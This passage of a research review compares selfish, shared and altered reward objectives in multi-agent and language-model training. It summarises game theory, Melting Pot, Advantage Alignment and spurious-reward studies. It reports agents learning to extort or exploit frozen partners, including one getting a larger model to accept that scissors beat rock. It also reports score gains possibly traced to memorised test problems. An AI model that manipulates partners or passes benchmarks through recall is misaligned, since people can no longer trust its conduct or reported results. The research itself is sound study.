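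The advantage disappears when opponents cannot observe preferences. In a large population, players respond only to what they expect of a typical opponent, so a rare individual with distorted preferences cannot change how others play. The distortion then lowers that individual's own payoff with no offsetting gain. *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences* (Ok and Vega-Redondo, 2001) showed that preferences for one's own true payoff are then stable in essentially any standard environment, provided that the population divides into many small groups. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) showed that in two-player games with a finite number of actions, if preferences are hidden and matching is random, a stable population plays a symmetric equilibrium of the true payoffs.

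When players can only partly observe each other's preferences, whether distortions survive depends on what players can learn about each other. Heifetz and colleagues gave an example in which distortions survive even though each firm sees the other's bonus with a random error. The error has a maximum size, so a firm can distinguish some bonuses from no bonus. They could not extend the example to games in general, because games with hidden preferences usually have many equilibria.

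Their companion paper considers firms that see each other's preferences perfectly in some encounters and not at all in the rest. If preferences are hidden in a share ρ of encounters, the duopoly population converges to a bonus of 24(1 − ρ)/(10 − ρ). This is 2.4 when preferences are always visible, about 1.26 when they are hidden in half of encounters, and 0.26 when they are hidden in nine out of ten. The same formula applies if preferences are always visible but rivals have no influence in a share ρ of encounters.

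The clarity of players' information about their opponents' preferences can matter more than how often they receive it. Dekel and colleagues found that an equilibrium in which any deviation lowers the deviating player's payoff may stop being stable if players can receive a signal that fully reveals their opponent's preferences, even if the signal is very rare. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, showed that every such equilibrium remains stable when the signal is almost uninformative, no matter how often players receive it.

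Players might also fake their preferences. If faking were free, rivals would ignore it, and the advantage would disappear. Heifetz and colleagues therefore charged each firm c times the square of the gap between its real and apparent bonus. With c = 1, some distortion survives in the duopoly population, where firms end up with a real bonus of about 1.96 and exaggerate it to about 2.45.

Another objection is that these models assume players always reach an equilibrium of the game as their altered preferences define it. In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton argue that this assumption is artificial, and the case for altered preferences can fail without it. In the duopoly, a firm that cares only about profit also earns 18 if it can bind itself to selling 6 units. The gain comes from committing to an output, and altering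 the objective is only one way to do that.

### Partners with the same preferences

According to Alger and Weibull's survey *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (2018), hidden preferences favour selfish payoff maximisers only when the population is so large and well mixed that people with the same rare preference almost never meet.

Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, worked out what happens when they do meet, as relatives or neighbours might. Preferences remain private, but people encounter others like themselves more often than chance alone would produce. Evolution then favours a player who maximises

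(1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x),

where x is the player's own action and y is the partner's. The first part is the player's ordinary payoff. The second is what the payoff would be if the partner acted in the same way, and Alger and Weibull call its weight, κ, the degree of morality. The stable value of κ equals the probability that someone with a rare preference meets another person who has it.

In the duopoly, two firms with κ = 0.5 each sell about 3.43 units and earn 17.6, and two with κ = 1 each sell 3 and earn 18. Moral restraint makes these firms sell less than profit maximisers, and it raises their profit because the partner is likely to show the same restraint. A sales bonus instead makes a firm sell more, which raises its profit because the rival responds by selling less.

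Self-play between copies of one learner is an extreme version of such matching. A learner that acquired κ = 1 through self-play would sell 3 units in any market it entered. A profit-maximising rival would respond by selling 4.5, and the learner would earn 13.5 instead of the 16 it would have earned as a profit maximiser. Private morality raises returns only with partners who are likely to share it.

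### Partners that adapt without seeing, and partners that do neither

A rival does not have to see the learner's objective to respond to it. Heifetz and colleagues point out that players who know very little about each other can still reach the equilibrium by adjusting to what they observe. Suppose each firm responds only to the quantity the other sold in the previous period. After firm i adopts the bonus of 3, it sells 5.5 units while the rival still sells 4, so firm i's profit drops to 13.75. The rival then cuts its sales to 3.25 units, and firm i earns about 17.9. By the third period firm i has made up its initial loss, and the quantities then approach 6 for firm i and 3 for the rival.

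If the rival neither sees the objective nor adjusts to the sales, only the direct effect remains, so the altered objective cannot raise the learner's return. The same is true when the learner has a fixed partner in the Stag Hunt. Fershtman and Judd likewise point out that an owner gains nothing from distorting a manager's incentives if the rival's manager does not react.

This limits what the theorem implies for held-out partners. If an artificial partner's policy is frozen, the learner can gain by changing the partner's behaviour only if that policy already reacts to other players during an episode. Freezing the learner's own policy matters less, because the partner can still adjust to it. For example, a learner that always sells 6 units earns 18 once a new profit-maximising rival has adapted to it, but only 12 against a rival that always sells 4.

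## Shared rewards among unfamiliar co-players: Melting Pot

A prosocial reward can help when the partner adapts to the learner. It is less clear whether such a reward helps when a designer trains a group of agents, freezes their policies and tests them with unfamiliar co-players. Leibo and colleagues built Melting Pot to run this kind of test. In their first experiments, they trained each of three algorithms twice, once on each agent's own reward and once on the group's average reward. With unfamiliar co-players, the agents trained on the average reward did worse overall but much better in a few games.

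### How the test works

Researchers can train their agents in a Melting Pot game in any way and for as long as they like. The test keeps the game's map, objects and rules but adds background players that the agents have not encountered before. The agents stop learning before the test, though an agent with memory can still respond to what it sees during an episode. A scenario is a game combined with a particular set of background players.

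The background players are trained agents, often with invented rewards that make them behave in a particular way. In Clean Up, where apples grow only if someone cleans a river, some background players mostly clean, some only eat, and some clean only while others are cleaning. To make this last type, Leibo and colleagues trained a network to pursue several goals and wrote a short script that switches between them.

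The tested agents outnumber the background players in resident scenarios and are outnumbered by them in visitor scenarios. A further test fills every position with a copy of the same trained policy, which exposes policies that work only when the other players behave differently from them.

The score is the average return of the tested players. The background players' rewards do not count, so an agent gains from helping them only if they respond in a way that benefits it.

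This measure affects which objective counts as altered. When only one visitor is tested, the result is that visitor's own return, so training on shared reward is clearly an alteration. When fourteen residents are tested, the result is their average return, which is close to what shared-reward agents train on, so selfish training is arguably the larger alteration.

Raw returns vary greatly between games, so Leibo and colleagues rescaled them with the help of two reference agents. One acts at random. The other, the exploiter, trains directly on the test scenario for its own reward. The normalised score is

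(R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min),

where R is the tested agents' average return and R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest that any agent achieved in that scenario. In one Stag Hunt scenario, the random agent earned 1.3 and the exploiter 54.4. Agents trained with a standard algorithm called A3C earned 28.6 on their own reward and 6.6 on shared reward, which gives scores of 0.51 and 0.10.

### Worse on average, better in a few games

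The 2021 study covered 21 games and about 85 scenarios. Besides A3C, it used V-MPO, a newer general-purpose algorithm, and OPRE, which was designed for games with several players. Each agent trained for a billion steps. The researchers trained each algorithm only once on each game, using published settings without tuning them. They omitted shared reward from purely competitive games, where the average reward is always zero.

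Each player's training reward was the group's average reward. In seven-player Clean Up, an apple added one seventh of a point to every player's training reward, no matter who ate it.

The table gives raw returns for V-MPO, which had the best average score in 2021. Commons Harvest is the open version, where a patch of apples never regrows once players eat all its apples. The "greedy" players harvest without restraint and shoot other players to remove them from the game.

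| Game and company | Trained on own reward | Trained on shared reward | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up: own training group | 0.0 | 188.6 | – |
| Clean Up: 3 visitors among 4 cleaners | 280.5 | 354.5 | 722.6 |
| Clean Up: 4 residents with 3 free riders | 0.0 | 28.4 | 0.0 |
| Commons Harvest: own training group | 16.3 | 65.7 | – |
| Commons Harvest: 14 residents with 2 greedy players | 16.2 | 24.5 | 16.1 |
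| Commons Harvest: 10 residents with 6 greedy players | 15.9 | 13.4 | 16.5 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: own training group | 7.3 | 18.6 | – |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: 1 visitor among 7 cooperators | 21.3 | 6.0 | 55.7 |
| Stag Hunt: own training group | 26.8 | 25.4 | – |
| Stag Hunt: 1 visitor among 7 stag hunters | 29.8 | 18.1 | 65.9 |
| Stag Hunt: 1 visitor among 7 hare hunters | 20.8 | 3.7 | 54.4 |

Clean Up provides the strongest evidence for shared reward. Selfish groups never learned to clean and ended training with no apples. Leibo and colleagues report that only the shared-reward agents learned policies significantly better than random play. With OPRE, however, selfish agents earned more than shared-reward agents in all three visitor scenarios, where the hosts did at least some of the cleaning.

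In Commons Harvest, the advantage of shared reward was large in the training group, smaller with two greedy strangers and gone with six. An agent benefits from restraint only if the apples it leaves behind are still there later.

Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), in *Melting Pot 2.0*, expanded the suite to more than 50 games and 250 scenarios and trained each algorithm three times per game. Shared reward again lowered scores on average, and again only shared-reward agents clearly beat random play in Clean Up. They also did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and the open and partnership versions of Commons Harvest. (In the partnership version, two players must work together to defend a room of apples.)

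### Unclear credit and lazy agents

Shared reward makes it harder for an agent to learn which of its actions were useful. In an eight-player game, seven eighths of the reward signal comes from what the other players earn, much of which has nothing to do with the agent's latest action.

The harm from sharing rewards is clearest where agents fail at their own training objective. In Chemistry: Metabolic Cycles, players carry molecules around to keep two linked sets of reactions going. OPRE agents trained on their own rewards averaged 237.9 in their training group, while those trained on the group's average reward reached only 5.1. Because the shared-reward agents were trained to maximise exactly this average, their low score reflects a failure to find a good policy, not difficulty with unfamiliar co-players.

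An agent trained on shared reward receives reward even when it does nothing, as long as its teammates do well. Researchers call an agent that learns to rely on others this way a lazy agent. Leibo and colleagues give two reasons for the poor results: lazy agents and the difficulty of telling which agent's actions earned the reward.

The test with copies shows how far agents can come to depend on each other. The shared-reward V-MPO group averaged 188.6 in Clean Up, but groups made of seven copies of one of its members averaged 13.5. The original group had apparently divided the work between cleaning and eating. Copies of an agent that does only one of these jobs do badly, because apples soon run out if nobody cleans and agents that only clean don't eat any. A division of labour can also break down when unfamiliar agents replace some of the group. Selfish training can make agents dependent on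 each other too. The OPRE agents that averaged 237.9 in Metabolic Cycles fell to 1.5 when they played with copies of themselves.

### Cooperation without a defence

Some shared-reward agents did well in training but poorly in the test. In the Stag Hunt, OPRE agents averaged 41.6 in their own group with shared reward and 29.5 without it. Among hare hunters, the shared-reward agents earned only 2.4, while the selfish ones earned 26.4. According to Leibo and colleagues, the shared-reward agents had trained only with cooperators, so they learned only to cooperate and defectors could exploit them.

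This is consistent with the result among hare hunters, since an agent that keeps hunting stag earns nothing with them. But it does not explain why shared-reward agents also did worse among stag hunters, where hunting stag is the right choice. The Prisoner's Dilemma result is even harder to explain. A cooperative V-MPO agent placed among seven cooperators should earn about as much as the 18.6 it earned in its own group, but it earned only 6.0.

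The rules of these two games may be the reason. Players walk around collecting items that stand for the available choices, then fire a beam at another player to trigger a round of the matrix game. Whoever earns less in that round is removed for 200 of the episode's 1,000 steps. If they tie, as two cooperators do, the player who was hit is removed. Agents training on shared reward have little reason to learn to fire first, since it hardly matters to them which of the two stays. Selfish agents do have a reason to learn it, and who stays matters a lot among strangers. Measuring how often shared-reward visitors get hit would test this conjecture.

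The contrast between visitors and residents appears across the whole suite. Excluding the purely competitive games, the raw returns for 2021 cover three algorithms in each of 30 visitor scenarios, which gives 90 comparisons. The selfish version earned more in 79 of them, and six of the eleven exceptions came from Clean Up. In resident scenarios, the shared-reward version earned more in slightly under half of the comparisons. These comparisons are not independent, because each algorithm trained only once on each game. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if much of the benefit of shared reward comes from playing with others trained the same way.

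The background players usually benefited from shared-reward visitors, but the visitors did not share in the gains. In scenarios without a resident majority, the background players' average return was higher with the shared-reward version of each algorithm. The exceptions were the chemistry and cooking games, where shared-reward agents had not learned the task and made poor partners.

### Why exploiters sometimes fail

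When three free riders joined four tested players in Clean Up, the shared-reward V-MPO agents earned 28.4 and the exploiters earned nothing. This is surprising because the exploiters had trained on the original reward, in the test scenario itself, with the same background players.

The inequality for perfect training does not apply here, because it requires the other players to be fixed, and the four exploiters learn together. Each is rewarded only for its own apples and does better by leaving the cleaning to the others, so nobody cleans. The designer, however, judges them by their average score. Leibo and colleagues suggest that exploiters with shared rewards would give a better estimate of the highest possible score.

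In other scenarios, the exploiters fail because their opponents are too strong to learn against. In King of the Hill, a team game about holding territory, one background team beat the exploiters by about 990 points but beat ordinary V-MPO agents by only 3. The V-MPO agents had the same objective as the exploiters, but they did better because they had trained against opponents that improved along with them, which gave them an easier start.

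The 2022 release contains a clearer example. In five scenarios of a repeated rock-paper-scissors game, exploiters trained with the successor to A3C did no better than random play. Agapiou and colleagues replaced them with exploiters trained with OPRE, which did well, so the first algorithm had failed to find a good policy even though one existed.

A weak exploiter can also set the top of the normalised scale too low, making mediocre agents appear to do well. The random agent, which sets the bottom of the scale, can inflate scores too. In Coins, a game in which players can take coins at each other's expense, it did so badly that every trained agent scored well, although none had learned to cooperate.

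### Why the Stag Hunt results changed

In the Stag Hunt, shared reward lowered returns in 2021, but shared-reward agents performed best in 2022. Results in the Prisoner's Dilemma also shifted in favor of shared reward. In 2021, the selfish version of every algorithm had earned higher returns than the shared-reward version in five of that game's six scenarios with unfamiliar co-players.

Chance in the single 2021 training runs probably doesn't explain the Stag Hunt result, because all three algorithms did worse with shared reward in all three scenarios with strangers. But several things changed between the releases.

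Agapiou and colleagues added PopArt, which rescales an agent's estimates of future reward, to A3C and OPRE. This may have helped those two algorithms, but V-MPO already used PopArt in 2021 and, like them, did worse with shared rewards. Agapiou and colleagues also retuned the algorithms, partly based on the total reward a group earned when its members played only with each other. Shared-reward agents try to maximise this total, so the new settings may have suited them better.

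The games also changed between releases. The first release had one eight-player Stag Hunt, and the tested agents were in the minority in all of its scenarios with strangers. The second has an arena version and a two-player version with repeated encounters. In a two-player game, an agent's own reward makes up half of the shared reward instead of an eighth, which makes it easier to learn how its own actions affect the reward. Peysakhovich and Lerer used the same weighting for their prosocial agents. Together, the new games and settings could have reversed the result, so the releases' different results do not amount to a failed replication.

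### Partial and mixed concern for others

Melting Pot compared fully shared reward with none at all. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, tried values in between, using an idea from psychology called social value orientation. They describe how reward is divided between an agent and the rest of its group as an angle,

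θ(R) = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward),

and give each agent a target angle, θ_SVO. The agent then maximises

U = own reward − w|θ_SVO − θ(R)|,

where w sets how much the target matters. An agent with a target of 0° prefers to keep everything, one with 45° prefers an equal split, and one with 90° prefers that the others get everything. This differs from adding up rewards. A 45° agent pays a penalty whenever the split is unequal, even if the inequality raises the group's total.

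McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents on Cleanup and on HarvestPatch, a game much like Commons Harvest. Each episode used five agents drawn at random. In some populations all agents had the same target, and in others the targets varied around an average. The table shows the group's total return and, in brackets, a measure of equality that runs from 0, when one agent gets everything, to 1.

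| Population | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 (0.90) | −10 (0.16) |
| All 45° | 666 (0.97) | 1 (0.54) |
| All 90° | 1,553 (0.29) | 564 (0.41) |
| Varied, average 45° | 764 (0.95) | 6 (0.38) |
| Varied, average 75° | 1,168 (0.76) | 1,939 (0.87) |

A moderate target achieved little. Populations of pure altruists earned far more in total, but a few agents collected most of the reward. Each agent wanted the others to have the apples, but some still had to eat them, and most agents settled into doing the work while a minority specialised in eating. McKee and colleagues treat this as a form of the lazy agent problem, because the agents stop pursuing rewards of their own.

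They conclude that varied populations produce more general policies, because the median agent earned more in them than in uniform ones (27.8 against 15.8 in HarvestPatch, and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup). But no population gave every agent a target of 75°, so the best result in Cleanup may be due mostly to the high average target. At 45°, where a direct comparison is possible, variety made only a small difference to total return.

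All of these agents also played with members of their own population. When the later study *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation* tested the idea with unfamiliar partners in a Stag Hunt, the advantage was small and depended on the training method.

McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, had people play Coins with 0° and 45° agents that had never played with humans in training. In Coins, a player earns one point for taking any coin, but the other player loses two points if the coin is their colour. Participants preferred the 45° agents, and some admitted to taking advantage of them and feeling guilty about it.

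In the last of three studies, participants chose whether to play another round with the agent or alone. The odds of choosing the agent roughly doubled with each extra point of perceived warmth on a five-point scale. Prosocial training might therefore benefit an agent whose partners are free to leave, because they may play more rounds with it. Its total earnings would also depend on how much those partners take from it, but the study focused on people's impressions and choices.

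### A contest that rewarded something else

In 2023, researchers ran a public contest on four Melting Pot games. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that 23 teams reached the final evaluation on 51 unseen scenarios, and eight of them beat the best earlier baseline. The winner followed hand-written rules for each game rather than a learned policy. These included rules for telling its own side from the background players.

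One of the successful learning entries trained on the sum of all players' rewards and addressed the credit problem by estimating each agent's contribution to the total. Its designers had to add background players during training because agents that had never faced competitors behaved badly in two of the games. This suggests that shared reward can work with strangers when designers address its known weaknesses, but the gain can't be measured because there was no matching entry trained on selfish rewards.

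High scores often coincided with low returns for the background players. In one recorded episode, two tested agents killed the only background player and then divided the territory between themselves. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that future contests should use several measures of social welfare and more varied scenarios. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes the Concordia Contest, which later applied the same kind of test to agents built on language models.

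Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, reanalysed the entries to find out which abilities their scores reflected. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the demands it made, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following a convention. Tešić and colleagues kept seven of these demands and modelled an entry's success on each one as

λ = (1 − δ)ρ + δθ,

where δ is 1 if the scenario makes the demand and 0 if it does not. The entry's ability to meet the demand is θ, and ρ is its base chance, which applies when the demand is absent. The predicted score is the product of the seven values of λ.

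The top entries stood out for their high base chance. They did best where the scenario did not require prosocial ability, while some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and following conventions. In this model, small differences in base chance have a large effect on the predicted score. If a scenario makes none of the seven demands, the predicted score is ρ⁷, which is about 0.70 for a base chance of 0.95 and 0.48 for one of 0.90.

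The estimates have weaknesses. Tešić and colleagues kept only demands associated with lower scores, and some of those appeared in few scenarios. The top two teams had excelled in some games and done badly in others, but the analysis did not account for differences between the games, so a high base chance could partly reflect which games an entry was good at. Because the model estimates abilities from scores, not from training rewards, it cannot show whether training on shared reward helped or hurt. It does support the narrower conclusion that an entry could win a contest meant to reward cooperation largely by doing well where cooperation was unnecessary.

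## Language models trained on shared, random or incorrect rewards

Unlike the agents in Melting Pot, which started training with no knowledge of the world, a language model has already learned habits from predicting large amounts of human text. These habits might make it easier to train the model to cooperate. They also mean that a reward unrelated to the task can raise the model's score just by making it use a helpful habit more often.

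In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained language models to play three two-player games. The original objective was the agent's own payoff. They compared training on that payoff with training on the sum of both players' payoffs, and with a changed update rule called Advantage Alignment.

### Three games and a drift towards greed

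Each game lasted ten rounds. The first game was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player scored 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 5 and the cooperator scored 0. The researchers labelled the actions A and B so that the models could not rely on recalling what they had read about the game.

In Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls. Each kind of item is worth either 1 or 10 to a player, and both players can see all the values. They state their demands at the same time, and if together they ask for more than there is, each gets a share in proportion to their demand.

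In each round of Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins whose values are hidden. Each player gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 and the other values each at 1, so they need to exchange messages to find out who should have the coins. If both demand everything, each gets five coins, which are worth 50 to one player and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5. If the player with the winning hand takes all ten, the average is 50.

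The ordinary training method was a version of GRPO, which samples a group of attempts and reinforces those that beat the group's average. The amount by which an attempt beats that average is its advantage. When models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families trained on their own payoffs in self-play, all of them ended up with the payoffs of greedy play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every model started above that level and gradually fell to it. In Trust-and-Split, the models told each other the truth about their hands but still demanded all the coins.

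### How Advantage Alignment changes the update

Let A_t be the learner's advantage in round t and B_t its partner's. Ordinary training reinforces the learner's action in round t in proportion to A_t. Training on summed payoffs uses A_t + B_t. Advantage Alignment uses

C_t = A_t + βγB_t(γA_{t−1} + γ²A_{t−2} + …).

The first term is the ordinary one. The bracket is a running record of how well the learner did in earlier rounds, with recent rounds counting for more because γ is below 1. B_t measures how good the current round's actions were for the partner, and β sets the weight of the added term. This term favours actions that help the partner when the learner has been doing well, but its sign flips when the learner has been doing badly, so it then favours actions that hurt the partner.

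Suppose β = 1, γ = 0.9, and an action lowers the learner's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. If the learner's advantage was +1 in each of the two previous rounds, the bracket is 1.71 and the action's credit is −1 + 0.9 × 2 × 1.71, or about 2.1, so training encourages it. If the advantage was −1 in both rounds, the credit is about −4.1. Summing the two payoffs would give the action a credit of 1 in both cases.

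The rule's derivation assumes that the partner chooses an action more often when it expects a higher reward from it. If high rewards for the learner tend to lead to high rewards for the partner in later rounds, the partner has an incentive to choose actions that increase the learner's reward. The update requires the partner's rewards, but only during training.

If β, the weight on the added term, is too large, agents can increase that term by doing badly themselves, because the product of two negative advantages is positive. Piche and colleagues therefore used the smallest β that reliably kept agents from learning to play greedily. This value ranged from 0.5 to 2, depending on the game.

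### What each kind of training earns

The table gives the payoff per round in Trust-and-Split to the agent named in the row, averaged over eight training runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Agent trained on | Partner trained on own payoff | Partner trained on summed payoffs | Partner trained with Advantage Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 27.5 | 50.6 | 30.0 |
| Summed payoffs | 17.5 | 49.9 | 37.1 |
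| Advantage Alignment | 26.2 | 44.9 | 41.6 |

Two agents trained on the sum of their payoffs do almost as well as the game allows. But when paired with a greedy stranger, such an agent earns 10 points less than a greedy agent would. An agent trained on its own payoffs earns more with either kind of partner, so designers choosing between own and summed payoffs face a Prisoner's Dilemma, like the owners in the duopoly.

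The choice between training on one's own payoffs ("greedy" training) and Advantage Alignment is a Stag Hunt. An agent trained with Advantage Alignment earns 41.6 with a partner trained the same way and 26.2 with a greedy partner, while a greedy agent earns 30.0 and 27.5 with those partners. By the threshold formula for that game, Advantage Alignment is the better choice if more than about 10% of partners are trained with it and the rest are greedy.

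That threshold is probably too low. Piche and colleagues paired agents by training run, so the 41.6 comes from agents playing with copies of themselves. If separately trained Advantage Alignment agents cooperate less well, the threshold is higher. The greedy and summed-payoff agents were new partners, however, so the evidence on resisting exploitation does come from a held-out test.

Split No-Comm shows the same pattern with scripted partners. Advantage Alignment agents averaged 109.8 when paired with each other, compared with 82.5 for two greedy players. With a greedy partner, they earned 82.0 and the partner earned 86.5. An unconditional cooperator earned only 68.3 with a greedy partner, which earned 141.7. When Advantage Alignment agents played with unconditional cooperators, they earned more than the cooperators did, 134 to 102.7. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they cooperated with cooperators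 and lost only the first round to a partner that always defected.

A deployed model may also meet opponents trained specifically to beat it. To simulate this, Piche and colleagues froze one agent and trained a new one against it to maximize the new agent's own payoff. Against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, run at low reasoning effort, the new agent began to profit at the other's expense after about 50 training steps. For example, it insisted that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this. Against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent learned to cooperate, because greed led to retaliation in later rounds.

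Advantage Alignment therefore raised the agent's own payoff with partners that reciprocate and slightly lowered it with greedy ones. In Split No-Comm, the gain required both the altered objective and training that included games against stored earlier versions of the agent. Without these opponents, the payoff fell from 111.4 to 82.7, the greedy level. With them but without the added term (β = 0), every run in all three games ended in greedy play.

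The method is also fragile. Two of the eight runs in Trust-and-Split ended in greedy play. With the same settings, all three runs of another model, Olmo3 7B, broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed text.

### Keeping the objective and varying the partners

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google (2026) obtained cooperation without altering the reward. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, they trained each agent on its own payoffs in a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each learner played half of its episodes against another learner and half against a simple opponent with five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The learner had to work out which kind of opponent it faced from how the game was played.

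The learners ended up cooperating under both algorithms the researchers tried. One of these was a standard algorithm, so the result does not depend on a special update rule. The learners ended in mutual defection if they played only each other or if the researchers told them who their opponent was.

Weis and colleagues explain this in three steps. First, playing against random opponents teaches an agent to adapt within an episode. Second, an adaptive agent can be extorted, meaning its opponent can take more than a fair share while leaving it just enough to make cooperating worthwhile. Third, when two agents try to extort each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation. Separate experiments supported the last two steps. A new agent learned to extort a frozen adaptive one, and two extorting agents became more cooperative when they then trained together.

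The second of these steps shows a risk of freezing a learner and deploying it, because an agent that only adapts well is easy to exploit. Piche and colleagues' frozen agents, by contrast, retaliated. However, the frozen agent that lost to extortion had trained only with the simple opponents, so agents trained with the full mixture may be harder to exploit.

Variety among opponents was not enough in Piche and colleagues' experiments, where stored opponents without the added term made no difference. But those opponents were all earlier versions of one agent, which differ from each other much less than randomly drawn strategies do. The learners also differed, since Google's agents were small networks that played only this game, although VentureBeat describes them as language models. It is still unclear whether random opponents would also keep a large language model from becoming greedy.

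### Rewarding inference instead of victory

In games with hidden roles, such as Werewolf and Avalon, some players secretly belong to an opposing team and the others try to identify them through discussion and votes. The natural training reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reward worked unreliably. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 during training and ended at about 0.38. In Avalon, it rose from 0.23 to only 0.39. A single win or loss depends on dozens of statements and votes, many of them by other players, so it is weak evidence of which of the learner's choices were good.

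Rewarding the model for correctly inferring who was on which team gave steadier progress. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from about 0.55 to 0.78 in Avalon and from 0.46 to 0.65 in Werewolf, and other model families improved too. In Werewolf, the gains were largest late in the game. Training raised the model's score for identifying the wolves from 0.42 to 0.53 on the first day of discussion and from 0.34 to 0.75 on the third, which suggests that the model had learned to use evidence as it accumulated.

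These figures measure the same inference that training rewarded, so they show success on the altered objective rather than the original one, which is to win. Zhang and colleagues report that play in full games also improved when they combined rewards for inference with rewards for influencing votes and trained all the roles on one side together. This method changes both the reward and the set of agents in training, so the improvement in play may not be due to the reward alone. The inference results do support the idea that a more informative reward can be easier to learn from than the true one, as it was for the bird with a limited ability to plan.

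### Random and incorrect rewards in mathematics

A reward that carries no useful information can also improve a language model's score. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems and tested them on MATH-500, a separate set of 500 problems. They replaced the reward for correct answers with each of several uninformative or incorrect ones. The table shows the gains, in percentage points, for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 and on AIME 2024, a harder competition. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500.

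| Reward | Pays when | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | The answer is correct | +29.1 | +15.3 |
| Majority vote | The answer matches the model's own most common answer before training | +27.1 | – |
| Incorrect | The answer matches a most common answer that was wrong | +24.1 | +10.2 |
| Random | A virtual coin lands heads | +21.4 | +10.2 |
| Format | The response contains a boxed answer | +13.8 | +10.3 |

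Training on any of these altered rewards improved performance over no training, but none outperformed the true reward. On MATH-500, Δ, which compares altered training with original training, is −7.7 for the random reward and −5.0 for the incorrect reward. These gaps are surprisingly small.

The gains also depended heavily on the model. Qwen2.5-7B, a related general-purpose model, improved clearly with every reward except the random one. Two versions of OLMo2 improved substantially only with the true reward, and Llama models improved little or got worse with spurious rewards. Smaller models were less likely to benefit than larger ones.

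AIME 2025 is the most novel of the three tests, since its problems appeared after the models' training data ended. The true reward had a clear lead on it, and the gains from the spurious rewards nearly vanished, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score changing by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

### A habit that random rewards can strengthen

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 solutions, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of solutions with code to 95.6%.

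Shao and colleagues tested whether this habit of using code caused the gains. When they made the untrained model begin its answers with a statement that it would use Python, its accuracy rose by 15.0 points. The format reward stopped helping when they gave it only for answers without Python. The incorrect reward still helped on MATH-500 under the same restriction, so code cannot explain all of the gains. Qwen2.5-7B was less accurate with code (39.9%) than without it (61.5%), and nearly all of its improvement came from switching away from code.

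Training on incorrect rewards can help a model learn because wrong labels are often close to the right answer, so the rewards may reinforce mostly sound reasoning. It is harder to explain how random rewards could help. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, so random rewards should raise the probability of each answer as often as they lower it.

Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, a rule that limits how far one update can change a probability. The usual setting gives each word a band from 0.8 to 1.2 times its old probability. Clipping blocks changes that would move a word further outside its band but allows changes that move it back. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, give the example of a word that starts at probability 0.85. The top of its band is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the word can only leave the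 band by falling below it, and any correction raises its probability. A word that starts at 0.5 has a band from 0.4 to 0.6 and can leave it in either direction, so its corrections are not one-sided. Over many updates, this difference makes the model do more of what it already tended to do.

When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance, though some runs still improved by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes their interpretation and argues that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how random the model's choices are. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), critics of that interpretation also argue that the clipping bias is too small to act as a learning signal and that models outside the Qwen family can improve too. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) also found that spurious rewards helped a Llama model,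 but only on two kinds of task.

### Had the model seen the test?

The most damaging criticism is that the improvement may partly reflect better recall of test problems the model had already seen. Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set of newer problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's completion rate dropped to zero, so it had evidently seen many of the MATH-500 problems before. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes a similar mechanism, in which spurious rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

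Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Only accurate rewards produced steady improvement on them, while random rewards made training unstable and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance. After training with accurate rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the model before this training, so the training had done more than make existing successes more frequent.

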